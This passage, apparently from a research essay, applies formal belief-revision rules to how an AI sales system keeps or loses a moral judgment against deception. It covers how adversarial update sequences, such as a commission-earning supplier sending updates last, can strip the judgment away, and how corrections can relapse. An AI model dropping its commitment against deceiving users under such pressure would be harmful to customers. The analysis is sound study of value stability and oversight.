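The construction uses one input for each level of the target. In a full reversal, the first input describes the worlds that are already on top and changes nothing, so an ordering with n levels takes n − 1 effective inputs. The m-first state has three levels, and two inputs reverse it. The system first accepts "m and not a" and then ¬m, which gives:

{¬ma, ¬m¬a} | {m¬a} | {ma}

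After the ten commitments, the ordering has 12 levels under natural revision, so 11 inputs reverse it. Under restrained revision, each of the 2,048 worlds has its own level, and the construction needs 2,047 inputs. No shorter series would work, because each input then moves only one world, and any two worlds that never move keep their order. Lexicographic revision also produces 2,048 levels, but the ordering can be reversed in far fewer inputs than Liberatore's construction uses. Accepting ¬m, then ¬a₁, and so on to ¬a₁₀ reverses it in 11 inputs, because each input moves half of all the worlds. These numbers count the inputs needed to reverse the entire ordering. They are a poor guide to the safety of m, which one input can remove under any of the rules.

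Liberatore proves that the three rules can split a level but never merge two, so worlds that differ in plausibility can never tie again. In the sales system's starting state, no level contains both a world with m and a world without it. Whatever inputs arrive, the most plausible worlds will all come from a single one of those starting levels, so the system will always believe either m or ¬m. It can switch between the two any number of times, but it can never suspend judgment. That seems a serious limitation for moral judgments, since doubt is often the right response to conflicting arguments. The numerical operator does not have this limitation.

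The same construction can also restore protection. If restrained revision has left the system in the a-first state, the operator can enter "m and not a" and then "m and a". The result is {ma} | {m¬a} | {¬ma} | {¬m¬a}, in which m is again more entrenched than the script. Anyone who can choose the inputs freely can therefore remove or restore m's protection. To make m last, someone has to restrict the inputs, add to them, or change how the system handles them.

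### Rehearsing the judgment

The simplest thing to add is m itself. As long as the system still believes m, rehearsal has no effect under natural revision and only breaks ties under restrained revision. Suppose that the system is in this state:

{ma} | {m¬a, ¬ma} | {¬m¬a}

If the system learned "not both" now, it would have no view on m. If it rehearses m first, m¬a moves ahead of ¬ma and the system keeps m. But the first rehearsal breaks every tie between worlds with m and worlds without it, and no such tie can form again because levels never merge, so later rehearsals leave the ordering unchanged.

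Rehearsal is much more powerful under lexicographic revision. Under this rule, any input survives the next one if the two are logically consistent, so m does too once it has been rehearsed. Two inputs in a row can still remove m, even if each is consistent with it. But if the operator rehearses m after every update, each update arrives when m is at its most entrenched, and no input consistent with m can ever remove it.

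This protection covers inputs that are not individually harmless. In the earlier example, the news that competitors mislead their customers (c) was enough to remove m by itself. After a rehearsal under lexicographic revision, the ordering in that example is:

{m¬c} | {mc} | {¬mc} | {¬m¬c}

If c arrives now, mc becomes the most plausible world and the system keeps m. Under natural or restrained revision, c would still make the system lose m, however often it had rehearsed m, because the original ordering had no ties to break. With lexicographic revision and constant rehearsal, the operator can also just check that each update does not contradict m, instead of trying it on a fresh copy of the system.

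The rehearsal schedule matters, however, because if the operator installs two updates between rehearsals, the system can lose m after the second and act without it until the next rehearsal. Developers who mix old training data into new data must also choose how often to repeat the old material.

An operator who rehearses several judgments has to decide which should have priority. Let n be "do not reveal customers' private data", and suppose the operator rehearses m and then n after every update. If the system learns that m and n conflict, it will give up m only because n came last in the routine. The operator could instead rehearse "m and n" as a single input, which would leave the choice between them to the older ordering. But then an update that contradicted only n could remove m as well, because rehearsing them together raises only the worlds where both judgments hold.

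Under the numerical operator, each rehearsal adds one to the system's firmness in believing m. Suppose the system starts out believing m with firmness k, accepts the script r times and rehearses m a total of s times. The world m¬a then has grade r and ¬ma has grade k + s, so the system keeps m after learning "not both" if r is less than k + s. Rehearsing m once for each repetition of the script preserves the original margin indefinitely, although a single input of ¬m still eliminates it.

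Rehearsal therefore works only if the operator can always enter m again after someone else enters ¬m. If someone enters ¬m after the latest rehearsal, the system believes ¬m until the operator re-enters m. This restores m whether ¬m came from an attacker or from someone correcting a mistake.

### Ruling out the alternatives

A more drastic method is to remove every world in which m is false. In *Irrevocable Belief Revision in Dynamic Doxastic Logic*, Segerberg (1998) proposed a form of revision that does this, partly because it captures some features of reasoning from a supposition, where someone holds a claim fixed and asks what follows from it.

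After irrevocable revision by m, the judgment is true in every world the system still considers possible. *Revision by comparison* (Fermé and Rott, 2004) describes such a belief as being as entrenched as a tautology, a sentence true in every world. *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) treats the same operation as a method of learning and calls it conditioning. On its definitions, an agent knows whatever is true in every world it still considers possible, so the system now knows m as well as believing it.

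The operator no longer needs to rehearse m. Each input consistent with m is satisfied by at least one world with m, and only worlds with m remain. The system therefore keeps m whether it handles those inputs by natural, restrained or lexicographic revision. In the example about competitors, only m¬c and mc are left, so the system accepts c and still believes m.

The operator has to use this method sparingly. In Rott's characterisation of irrevocable revision, accepting p and then q gives the same beliefs as accepting "p and q" at once. If the sales system accepted m, the script and "not both" irrevocably, it would have no worlds left, because the three cannot all be true. An agent that accepts every input irrevocably cannot recover when its inputs conflict. The order matters too, because a system that had already accepted the script and "not both" irrevocably would have ruled out m for good.

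It is less clear what the system should do if it receives ¬m after ruling out every world where ¬m is true. It cannot accept ¬m and remain consistent. Under Rott's condition, it would accept a contradiction, from which everything follows. Rott notes that one can instead stipulate that such an input changes nothing. The system then violates Success, as it also would under rules that allow it to reject an input, such as Fermé and Rott's irrefutable revision.

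Liberatore studies a version he calls radical revision. It keeps the excluded worlds on a last level, and he describes them as remaining impossible forever. But he also proves that an input true only in one of those worlds makes all worlds tie, which leaves the system with no opinions. The same happens if ¬m arrives after the system has accepted m by radical revision. If ¬m arrives a second time, the system accepts it and moves every world with m to the last level, so two inputs have taken it from treating m as beyond question to treating ¬m as beyond question. Whether "irrevocable" means permanent thus depends on how a definition handles inputs that are true only in excluded worlds, which many definitions treat as a technicality.

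*Irrevocable Belief Revision and Epistemic Entrenchment* (2000) quotes Segerberg's explanation that an agent cannot give up an irrevocable commitment within the current debate. An agent who no longer wishes to honour it in effect abandons the debate, perhaps to start another with different commitments. To start another debate for the sales system, someone would have to replace its whole epistemic state. Whoever makes m irrevocable needs control of the inputs only at that moment, but afterwards even they cannot correct m by supplying further inputs.

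### Rebuilding the state from a list

The operator can also keep the commitments on a ranked list outside the system and recompute the system's beliefs whenever the list changes. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006) propose treating iterated revision this way in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*. They argue that if the facts do not change, the weight of a piece of information should depend on how reliable it is rather than on when it arrived. They also suggest that their basic conditions suit other tasks, such as combining goals of different importance. Importance is closer than reliability to what an operator would mean by ranking m above the script.

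If no two items share a rank, the operator works down the list from the top, adding each item that is consistent with those already added and skipping the rest. Suppose m is first, "not both" is second and a is third. The system accepts m and "not both" and skips a, regardless of the order in which the three arrived. If ¬m arrives later, the system skips it if the operator places it anywhere below m, but accepts it and skips m if the operator places it above m.

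Delgrande and colleagues' main condition is that lower-ranked items can never remove anything the agent accepts on the basis of higher-ranked ones. Success is then guaranteed only for what is at the top of the list. A judgment there is permanent for as long as it stays at the top, however many lower-ranked inputs contradict it. They also mention a softer kind of priority, under which enough repetitions of one item outweigh a contradictory item ranked just above it. Repeated contrary inputs could then outweigh m, much as they can under the numerical operator.

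Even with m ranked high, the system can still believe that it should follow a deceptive script if the operator ranks other items badly. Suppose that m is first, a is second and "not both" is third. The system accepts m and a, then skips "not both" because it contradicts them. It still believes that it should not deceive users for gain, but also that it should follow a script that contains a lie, because it has refused the information that the two conflict. If a and "not both" share a rank, the system could keep either one alongside m. Two of the methods that Delgrande and colleagues discuss accept only what follows in either case, so the system believes m and has no view on the script. The system drops the script only if the operator ranks information about what the script contains above the instruction to follow it.

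Ordinary iterated revision is the special case in which the newest item always ranks highest. Delgrande and colleagues prove that, in this case, their basic conditions imply Recalcitrance, the characteristic postulate of lexicographic revision. If an agent starts with no opinions, lexicographic revision gives the same beliefs as working down the list from the newest item. An operator whose system follows this rule can therefore rebuild the system's state by clearing it and entering the items in order, from the lowest-ranked up to m.

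The system cannot clear its own state by ordinary revision. Liberatore proves that a revision rule cannot return an agent to having no opinions if the rule satisfies Success and leaves the state unchanged when the input is a tautology. The operator therefore needs a fresh copy of the system or some other way to reset it. Otherwise, commitments that the operator had deleted from the list would still break ties in the ordering, and the system might go on believing them.

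Rebuilding gives the operator more control than rehearsal because it fixes the priority of every commitment, not only m. Unlike irrevocable revision, it also lets the operator correct m by editing the list. But it works only if every input goes through the list and the operator decides who may change the ranks. Anyone who can rank the script and "not both" above m can remove m at the next rebuild without entering ¬m.

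## What does lasting protection cost when the judgment is mistaken?

Rehearsal, irrevocable revision and a ranked list protect m whether or not m is right. Natural and restrained revision can preserve a mistake even without these additions. Condition D protects m from updates that are each harmless on their own, but it can also reverse a correction that the system has already accepted.

### A correction that comes undone

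Let m now stand for a mistaken judgment, "do not mention faults in the products on sale", while a is still the commitment to follow the sales script. If the system believes m and then accepts a, restrained revision leaves it in this state:

{ma} | {m¬a} | {¬ma} | {¬m¬a}

The operator notices the mistake and enters ¬m. Later the operator finds, for unrelated reasons, that the script was wrong too, and enters ¬a.

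| Rule | Best world after ¬m | Best world after ¬m, then ¬a | Final verdict on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | ¬ma | m¬a | believes m again |
| Restrained | ¬ma | m¬a | believes m again |
| Lexicographic | ¬ma | ¬m¬a | still rejects m |

Under natural and restrained revision, the correction (¬m) moves only ¬ma to the top and leaves ¬m¬a at the bottom. When the system gives up the script, the best remaining world is m¬a, so the system goes back to hiding faults. It can accept that it was wrong about faults or about the script, but not about both. Lexicographic revision raises both ¬m worlds, so the system keeps the correction when it gives up the script.

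D keeps m¬a ranked above ¬m¬a when the system accepts ¬m, so later learning ¬a makes the system believe m again. To detect this relapse, an operator has to test ¬a on a copy that has already been corrected. Testing a copy of the original system would not reveal the problem, because that system already believes m.

The correction can fail in more ways when the system has more commitments. The system in this example believed m and then accepted ten further commitments under restrained revision. If it accepts ¬m and later drops any one of the ten, it believes m again. For ¬m to survive every later input consistent with it, each of the 1,024 worlds without m must become more plausible than every world with m. Restrained revision would move these worlds one at a time, which takes 1,024 inputs, whereas lexicographic revision needs only ¬m. Natural revision also needs only ¬m in this series, but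 it then loses the ten commitments.

The numerical operator keeps the correction in the small example. If the system believed m with firmness k and a with firmness f, then after revision by ¬m the world ¬m¬a has grade f and m¬a has grade f + 1. Unlike the bare ordering, these grades encode the fact that the script is equally doubtful with or without m.

Baltag and Smets (2011) give an example with the same structure in *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth*. A pollster, Charles, believes that Mary will vote Democrat. He thinks it less plausible that she will stay at home, and least plausible that she will vote Republican, which is what she will in fact do. He learns that she will not vote Democrat and concludes that she will not vote. If he then learns that she will vote, natural revision returns him to the false belief that she will vote Democrat, while lexicographic revision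 leads him to believe, correctly, that she will vote Republican.

They treat the two rules as different degrees of trust. Natural revision suits a rumour that Charles barely believes, and lexicographic revision suits a source that he trusts strongly but not absolutely. On this reading, his relapse is a sensible response to a rumour, but an operator who has thought carefully about a correction would hardly want the system to treat it like a rumour.

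### Which rules reach the truth in the long run?

A single example can show that a rule fails, but not how often. In *Kevin Kelly*, a Carnegie Mellon University page about his research, the philosopher finds it astounding that nobody had asked whether the proposed rules for belief revision are particularly good at finding true beliefs. Formal learning theory provides a way to ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), it studies how an agent should use observations to reach correct and informative conclusions. A common standard of success is convergence in the limit, which allows an agent to change its mind many times as long as it eventually settles on the truth. *Means-Ends Epistemology* explains that such an agent may never be certain it has done so.

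Baltag and colleagues applied this standard to revision rules. In their set-up, exactly one world is actual, and the agent receives an endless sequence of observations. The observations are all true, and every true observation on a fixed list of possible observations eventually appears. A rule learns a problem if some starting plausibility ordering guarantees that, whichever world is actual, that world eventually becomes and remains the single most plausible one. A problem is learnable if at least one method of any kind can succeed at it.

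They proved that lexicographic revision and conditioning, which removes every world where the input is false, can learn every learnable problem. Natural revision cannot, and three worlds are enough to show it. Suppose that a product has a faulty battery, a faulty casing or both, and that inspectors report faults but never report that a part is sound. The system starts with this ordering:

{battery only} | {casing only} | {both}

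In fact both parts are faulty, and the inspectors alternately report faults in the battery and the casing, starting with the battery. Natural revision moves "casing only" to the top after each casing report and "battery only" back to the top after each battery report. The system alternates forever between two false beliefs, even though the reports are true and compatible.

A different starting order would not help. If "both" started ahead of "battery only" or tied with it, the system could never learn that only the battery was faulty, since every true report would fit "both" equally well. The same holds for the casing. So "both" must start behind the other two, and natural revision never moves it to the top. Restrained revision also fails, because it breaks ties but never lets "both" overtake a world ahead of it. Under lexicographic revision, "both" moves to second place after the first report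 about the battery and to first place after the first report about the casing. Later true reports leave it there.

The sales system enters the same kind of loop if the operator keeps repeating ¬m and ¬a, which is an obvious way to respond to a relapse. Under natural and restrained revision, each correction switches the system between m¬a and ¬ma, so it always holds one of the two mistakes.

A sequence can even be one true sentence repeated, if the sentence is about the agent's own beliefs. In another case from Baltag and Smets, Charles starts with his original opinions and repeatedly hears that either Mary will vote Republican or he is wrong about whether she will vote Democrat. On the first hearing, natural revision makes him believe that she will not vote. The same sentence now counts against this new belief, so on the second hearing he goes back to believing that she will vote Democrat,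 and the cycle never ends. Lexicographic revision reaches the truth on the second hearing. Reviewers who tell a system only that its current judgment is wrong give it roughly this kind of feedback.

Baltag and Smets proved that with finitely many worlds, any sequence of true inputs eventually settles an agent's beliefs under lexicographic revision, although the rest of its ordering of the worlds may keep changing. They conclude that more conservative rules make it harder for an agent to get closer to the truth, even when all its new information is true.

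### The starting order still matters

Lexicographic revision also depends on where the agent starts. Gierasimczuk and Skafte's *Truth-Tracking by Belief Merge* gives an example with two worlds, x and y. One possible observation is true in both worlds and the other only in y. An agent that starts out preferring y can never discover that x is actual, because every observation it could receive in x also fits y. An agent that starts out preferring x will switch to y if the second observation arrives, and if it never does, the agent's initial preference was correct.

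A mistaken moral judgment can be impossible to correct in the same way. If the system initially ranks a world in which m holds as the most plausible, and every true input it will ever receive also fits that world, no amount of true information will make it give up m under any of the three rules.

Sometimes no starting order with a most plausible world lets an agent find the truth. Suppose an agent wants to identify a whole number and receives only reports of the form "it is at most k". The number is 8, so the agent hears "at most 8", "at most 9" and so on. If its first guess is 5, every report fits the guess and the agent never changes it. To succeed, it has to prefer larger numbers to smaller ones without limit, so its starting order can have no most plausible world. Baltag and colleagues proved that a rule that leaves beliefs alone whenever the input confirms them cannot solve this problem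 from an order with a most plausible world. All three standard rules leave confirmed beliefs alone.

Lexicographic revision and conditioning avoid this difficulty if the agent can also observe negations, such as "it is not at most 7". An ordinary list of worlds, from most to least plausible, is then enough, because the agent needs one true observation against each of the finitely many worlds initially ranked above the actual one.

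### Errors that someone later corrects

The results so far assume that every input is true. Baltag and colleagues also consider sequences with finitely many false inputs, each followed later by its exact negation. Conditioning fails because a single false input permanently rules out the actual world. Natural revision cannot learn every learnable problem even when all inputs are true. Lexicographic revision still succeeds whenever the agent can observe negations.

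Under lexicographic revision, correcting a mistaken judgment removes its effect entirely. If an agent accepts p, then any series of other inputs, and then ¬p, its final ordering of worlds is the same as if it had never accepted p. This is because an input determines the order of two worlds only if every later input has the same truth value in both. Since ¬p differs in truth value between two worlds exactly when p does, the earlier p no longer determines the order of any pair once the agent accepts ¬p.

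This works just as well against a true judgment, because the rule does not distinguish a correction from a new mistake. One input of ¬m cancels every earlier rehearsal of m, however many there were, and the only remaining support for m comes from the ordering that was in place before the first rehearsal.

The correction also has to be the exact negation of the mistaken judgment, m. If the operator combines it with the script, as "a and not m", the mistake can return under C2 when the system later learns ¬a, as in the conflict with Parikh's axiom. An operator who wants a correction to last should therefore enter it on its own, even under the rule that handles corrections best.

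### Remembering and predicting

In the learning problems above, an agent must work out which world is actual from reports that may come in any order. Kelly instead studied agents that try to predict the next observation from earlier ones. In 1999 he showed that strict forms of minimal change can lead to what he called inductive amnesia, in which an agent can predict future observations only if it forgets past ones.

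Suppose the sales system expects no complaints on Monday or Tuesday. A complaint arrives on Monday, so the system expects another on Tuesday, but none comes. Under natural revision, the most plausible worlds without a complaint on Tuesday are the ones the system ranked highest at the start, and those have no complaint on Monday either. The system therefore concludes that Monday's complaint never happened. Restrained revision gives the same result, but under lexicographic revision the system still believes that a complaint came on Monday and none came on Tuesday.

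The system could avoid the problem by drawing no conclusion about Tuesday from what happened on Monday. It would then remember everything but stop learning from experience. Losing the belief looks worse than the earlier counterexamples to natural revision, because the belief is a true observation that nothing has challenged. A defender can hardly say the system has reason to doubt it.

Kelly proposed that designers of revision rules should treat avoiding inductive amnesia as a constraint. This would mean accepting larger changes to the ordering than natural revision makes. That is less of a concession if Rott is right, in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, that minimal change is a dogma, although many belief revision theorists have proclaimed it the foundation of their subject.

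### When natural revision does learn

Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, found that natural revision can learn a broad class of problems, those in which each world has a finite set of observations that are true together only in that world. The product example does not meet this condition, because no report of a fault establishes that the other part is sound. It would if inspectors could also report sound parts. More generally, natural revision can learn any problem with finitely many worlds if the agent can observe negations as well as positive facts. Many applications have only finitely many worlds.

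In their proof, the agent starts with all worlds tied. Each true observation then fits something the agent still considers most plausible, so the actual world stays at the top. The other worlds drop from the top as observations exclude them, until only the actual world remains there. Since no input contradicts the agent's beliefs, restrained and lexicographic revision would give the same beliefs.

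This limits how the result applies to protected judgments, since an agent whose worlds are all tied has no opinions to protect. Baccini and colleagues found that, for the four worlds given by two basic sentences, with negations observable, natural revision is guaranteed to learn the whole truth only if it starts from the tied ordering. So if the sales system starts out believing m, it might be in a world where some sequence of true observations would never lead it to the whole truth.

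They also characterised the starting orders that work for any problem with finitely many worlds. At a minimum, each world must have at least one observation that is true in it and in no more plausible world. Otherwise natural revision will never move it to the top. In the state where the correction was undone, ¬m¬a fails this test. The most plausible world without m is ¬ma and the most plausible world without a is m¬a, so neither correction alone can move ¬m¬a to the top, even when both corrections are right.

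Natural revision also loses its guarantee when some inputs are false, even if someone corrects them all. Suppose the system starts with no opinions, wrongly accepts a and then m, and afterwards accepts ¬m and ¬a. Both mistakes have now been directly corrected, but natural revision leaves the system believing neither m nor ¬m, and accepting ¬a again does not help. Baccini and colleagues use an example of this form. The outcome is worse under restrained revision, which breaks the tie between m¬a and ¬m¬a in favour of m, so the system ends up believing m again.

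### What carries over to ethics?

In these theorems, the inputs describe a world that does not change. If there are moral truths, they might serve as that fixed world. If there are none, one could still ask whether a system converges on some other fixed target, such as the judgments its operator would endorse after careful thought. That makes the theorems easier to apply, but success then means only agreement with the operator, who may be wrong.

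Lexicographic revision can still converge if its target changes a limited number of times. Suppose an operator changes its policy twice and enters the negation of each earlier input that no longer holds. The inputs that were true only under the old policies then count as corrected errors, so revision can converge on the final policy. If the policy never stops changing, revision has no final policy to converge on.

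The requirement that errors be finite and corrected is harder to meet, because moral inputs often come from people who disagree. If one group keeps entering m and another keeps entering ¬m, every rule that satisfies Success makes the system switch sides indefinitely. A single false input that nobody retracts can also leave the system wrong. In the original example, the system accepts the script and then learns that it conflicts with m, "do not deceive users for gain". If m is right and the script is wrong, natural and restrained revision reach the truth, while lexicographic revision leaves the system wrong about both. If the script is right and m is wrong, the results are reversed.

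Completeness fails less visibly, because developers write value updates only about questions they have thought of. If no input ever bears on a judgment, the system keeps its starting verdict under all three rules, so the verdict's stability is not evidence that it is right. This gap seems likely to matter, since many past moral mistakes were judgments that few people at the time thought to question.

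Pooling information from several sources can make it more complete, but the method of pooling matters. Gierasimczuk and Skafte study groups whose members each receive only part of the truth but together receive all of it. If the members use conditioning and the group keeps only the worlds that nobody has eliminated, the group learns whatever a single fully informed agent could. Lexicographic revision is harder to combine. In one of their examples, one member receives the decisive observation and comes to prefer the actual world, while the other never receives it and keeps preferring the wrong one. If the group keeps only the preferences its members share, it prefers neither world. A company that merged the value judgments of several separately updated systems by keeping only what they agreed on could therefore lose a good correction.

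Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems imply only that the system will eventually stop being wrong. They put no bound on how long it may act on a mistaken judgment before the observation that would correct it arrives. For a system that deals with customers every day, the length of that delay may matter more than the eventual correction.

If a series of value updates is neither mostly true nor eventually complete, the theorems no longer give a reason to prefer lexicographic revision. Under that rule, the final judgment on m may depend on which inputs happened to come last, whereas under natural and restrained revision it may depend on which judgments came first. To choose between the rules, an operator needs evidence from outside the sequence about whether the starting judgments or the later inputs are more likely to be wrong.

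## Should the newest moral input outrank older ones?

Lexicographic revision favours later commitments when a conflict comes to light, while natural and restrained revision generally favour older ones. Researchers sometimes prefer recent information without defending that choice. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014), for example, ranks observations by recency but describes this as a convention that simplifies the exposition. Anyone who wants to rank moral judgments by date needs a better reason, such as evidence that an input's date indicates how good it is.

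### Does experience favour later inputs?

The argument for recency is that later moral inputs deserve more weight because they rest on more experience than earlier ones, and more experience makes moral judgment more reliable.

Both premises are plausible when a reform corrects an old prejudice. Suppose a sales system firmly believes it may offer immigrants worse terms. It then accepts that it ought to treat all customers equally but sees no conflict, much as people have often professed equality while making exceptions to it. Later it learns that the two beliefs are incompatible. Lexicographic revision keeps the belief in equal treatment and gives up the prejudice, whereas natural and restrained revision keep the prejudice because it came first. If the reformers had listened to the customers whom the old policy harmed, they knew something relevant that the people who wrote it had ignored.

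Suppose the system starts with the judgment m, that it should not deceive users for gain, and a supplier who earns a commission on each sale sends it a series of updates. The supplier tells the system to put closing the sale first, and later points out that this sometimes requires misleading the customer. Under lexicographic revision, the system then gives up m. The supplier may well have learned more about what sells between updates, but knowing what sells does not make anyone a better judge of whether deception is wrong. If the system gives later inputs more weight, the supplier can also gain influence just by sending its updates last.

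In both cases, the system holds a firm older judgment, accepts a newer commitment and then learns that they conflict. A rule that uses only the ordering and the inputs must treat the cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The cases differ in who supplied the newer commitment and what those people knew. Rott demands that recency count systematically if it counts at all, but this does not help here because it leaves open whether recency should count.

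Even if both premises are true, they do not justify always accepting the latest input. Suppose two independent sources, each right 80 percent of the time, have told the system that m is true, and a later source, right 90 percent of the time, says that m is false. If m was initially as likely to be true as false, the two earlier reports favour it by 16 to 1 and the later report counts against it by 9 to 1. The resulting odds are 16 to 9 in favour of m, a probability of 64 percent. Yet if the system takes the latest report as its input, Success requires it to reject m.

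### Does survival favour older judgments?

The argument for ranking older judgments higher assumes that surviving many challenges is evidence of soundness. Age alone is not enough, since a judgment may be old only because nobody questioned it. Surviving a challenge is evidence only if an unsound judgment would have been more likely to fail it. If a sound judgment survives a typical challenge 95 percent of the time and an unsound one 50 percent of the time, surviving five independent challenges multiplies the odds that a judgment is sound by about 25.

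An old prejudice may have lasted because the people it harmed could not object, or because nobody listened when they did. In that case, its survival is very weak evidence that it is right. The survival of the rule against deceiving people for gain is stronger evidence, because those who would profit from breaking it have always had a motive to find good arguments against it.

A judgment's survival inside an AI system may be even weaker evidence that it is right. Natural and restrained revision preserve m through any series of individually harmless updates, whether m is right or wrong, so an operator who sees m survive 500 such updates gains no evidence that m is right.

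Booth and Meyer give an example in which restrained revision preserves a belief that ends up looking false. A teacher believes that one of the boys in her class won a mathematics competition. She interviews the boys in turn, and each tells her that the winner was either himself or one of the girls, which she accepts. Each statement is compatible with her original belief, so under restrained revision she keeps it and concludes that the last boy she interviewed won. But if there are at least two boys and only one winner, the statements together imply that a girl won, which is the result lexicographic revision gives.

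### Evidence, instructions and wants

Both arguments treat moral inputs as evidence about what is right, but an input can also be an instruction or a change in what someone wants. Suppose a sales system has always quoted prices with tax and receives the input "quote prices without tax". A researcher might have found that customers understand such prices and aren't misled. The operator might have ordered the change. Or customers who used to want prices with tax might now prefer them without.

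If the input is evidence, its weight should depend on its reliability, as Delgrande and colleagues argue for an unchanging world. Whether a practice misleads people does not depend on when the researcher reported it. *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* describes an agent that normally prefers later information but gives priority to reliability, so it believes Peter over the less reliable John. Spohn's numerical method suits this kind of input. Success is implausible for the researcher's conclusion, which may be wrong. It is much more plausible for the claim that the researcher reached that conclusion, which the system can accept without revising its judgment about prices.

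The fact that an instruction is newer is itself a reason to follow it over an older one. An operator with the authority to give an instruction normally has the authority to replace it, even with a worse one. Lexicographic revision is therefore the closest fit for instructions from a single authority. The success postulate is also plausible, but only within the limits of that authority. An operator's instruction can make it true that the system ought to quote prices without tax, but it cannot make deception acceptable. If ordered to deceive, the system should accept that the operator gave the order, but it can still believe m.

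A later instruction may also be meant to apply only briefly. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) gives the example of a father who has told his children that they may watch television only if they eat dinner, and may eat dinner only if they do their homework. He then says that today they may watch television without doing their homework. The permission prevails today, but both commands should apply again tomorrow, so a system should not delete either of them.

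When people report what they want, the latest credible report should usually prevail, however long they wanted something else. The success postulate is plausible here because people generally, though not always, know what they want. Lexicographic revision is adequate if the system needs to know only what customers want now. But a new preference does not show that the old reports were false, so strictly this is a case for updating rather than revision. The system can avoid the conflict by dating each report, since a customer can want prices shown with tax in March and without tax in June.

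A change in what the operator wants also has little bearing on m. If the operator starts to care more about sales, the system learns what would please the operator, but not that deceiving users is any less wrong.

### Rank and date in law

Legal systems have long had to deal with conflicts between norms adopted at different times. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) describes three traditional principles for resolving them. A rule from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source (*lex superior*), a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a more specific rule over a more general one (*lex specialis*). Rank takes priority over date and specificity. A new statute therefore prevails over an old one, but a constitution prevails over both, however old it is.

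If m had constitutional rank and sales scripts had ordinary statutory rank, each new script could replace the last without displacing m. The operator could still correct m with an amendment of equal rank. The three standard revision rules cannot reproduce this arrangement, because their inputs carry no rank. A list can reproduce it if the operator sorts the items by rank and puts newer ones first within each rank. Success then holds only for inputs of the highest rank, much as a court may refuse to apply a new statute that violates the constitution.

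Law also keeps facts separate from norms. Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *Changing Legal Systems*, argue that the facts of a case are evidence for applying norms, so changing the norms should not change the facts. On this approach, "the script contains a lie" would be a finding of fact and would not be ranked against the script. This prevents the earlier failure, in which the system kept both m and a deceptive script because the operator had given too low a rank to the information that they conflicted.

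However, a norm's high rank does not show that it is right, since a constitution can entrench prejudices as well as rights. Giving m constitutional rank makes sense only if the operator has independent grounds for m, and someone must have the power to amend it.

When norms of equal rank conflict, the later one often prevails, but this principle can clash with the preference for the more specific norm. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a new statute that lets private companies running federal roads use the roadside commercially. An older rule gives electricity distributors the right to use the roadside for their networks. If the road company wants to charge the distributor a fee, the later rule supports the company, while the older but arguably more specific rule supports the distributor. Lawyers could dispute which rule is more specific, since the older one covers a particular kind of user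 and the newer one a particular kind of road.

Recency also does not determine which older norm must go. Suppose the law states that Brasília is the capital and that the federal administration must be in the capital. A new rule then puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. Removing either old rule, or both, would restore consistency. Maranhão and colleagues think a formal model should show this indeterminacy, because lawyers face it.

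### Repealing a rule

Formal work on legal change shows that a theory of belief revision can miss a lot when it is applied to rules. Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016), in *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, replace AGM's sentences with pairs of sentences. Each pair represents a rule by stating a condition and what ought to hold when it is met. Maranhão and colleagues report that for two ways of deriving obligations from such rules, the postulates for revision are consistent but those for contraction, which removes a rule, are not. In ordinary AGM, one can define either operation in terms of the other, but with rules, an account of how to adopt a norm may not provide an account of how to repeal one.

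Governatori and Rotolo describe a different problem, in which a form of contraction satisfies all the AGM postulates but still produces absurd law. Suppose a rule requires people with high incomes to pay the top rate of tax, and Nino has a high income. The system concludes that the top rate applies. If it then withdraws the claim that Nino's income is high, this method builds a new set of rules from the remaining conclusions. Under the new rules, the top rate applies whatever a person earns, so correcting the evidence in one case has changed the law for everyone.

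They also distinguish two ways of removing a norm. Annulment cancels its past and future effects, whereas abrogation leaves at least some past effects in place. In their example, people with incomes below 5,000 euros count as needy and qualify for free housing. The legislature then lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and gives needy people medical aid. Lawyers might argue that someone who earns 4,000 euros keeps the housing right acquired under the old rule but does not get medical aid.

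Under C2, a later ¬p undoes the effects of an earlier p on what the system believes. This suits evidence, since a false claim was never a good basis for further conclusions, but it suits instructions less well. If an operator withdraws an instruction to give a discount, customers who have already bought at the lower price should normally keep the discount.

Governatori and Rotolo concluded that revision techniques capture abrogation and annulment only partially, and that changes with retroactive effect need a model with explicit times. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, was more optimistic, finding that ideas from base revision, which changes the explicitly stated rules instead of everything that follows from them, can capture significant aspects of abrogation and annulment under some restrictions. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) instead addresses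 conflicts between rules by changing which rule has priority. An operator could likewise lower m's rank without adding the claim that m is false to the system.

### Fitting the rule to the source

Booth and Meyer, who advise agents to switch rules as circumstances change, give an example in which the right rule depends on whether the information comes from one source or many. An agent accepts p and then repeatedly hears "if p then q" and "not q". Under restrained revision, the agent keeps p however often this happens. That may be reasonable if one source keeps repeating itself, but it is unreasonable if each pair of statements comes from a different source, because many sources have then in effect denied p.

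They also question why the newest input should have such prominence, since even restrained revision satisfies Success, the requirement that the newest input be accepted. Without that requirement, the available rules would range from lexicographic revision to backwards revision, in which older information always has priority. This wider range seems right for moral evidence, because the system could then reject an argument it finds weak. An operator would have less reason to use backwards revision for its own instructions, because a new instruction could never override an earlier one.

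*On Mixed Iterated Revisions* suggests that an agent could treat every new input as a natural revision at first and promote it to a lexicographic one if later observations indicate that it holds generally. Such a probation period seems sensible for a new moral principle, but it is harder to say what would count as passing. If the principle must agree with the system's other judgments, a reform that challenges many of them will fail. If the test is the source's past record, the source could send sound advice until the system trusted it and then send a bad principle.

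The system therefore also needs to be able to revise its estimate of a source's reliability. *Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* gives an example in which an agent has two conflicting pieces of information about whether Anne is dating John, and initially treats them as equally reliable. The agent then learns that Anne has a twin sister who is dating John. This makes the information that Anne is dating him less reliable, so the agent concludes that she is not. Similarly, a sales system that learned of the supplier's commission could give less weight to all the supplier's earlier updates. To do so, it would need a record of who sent each update, which a plausibility ordering does not contain.

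## Which rule do repeated fine-tunes resemble?

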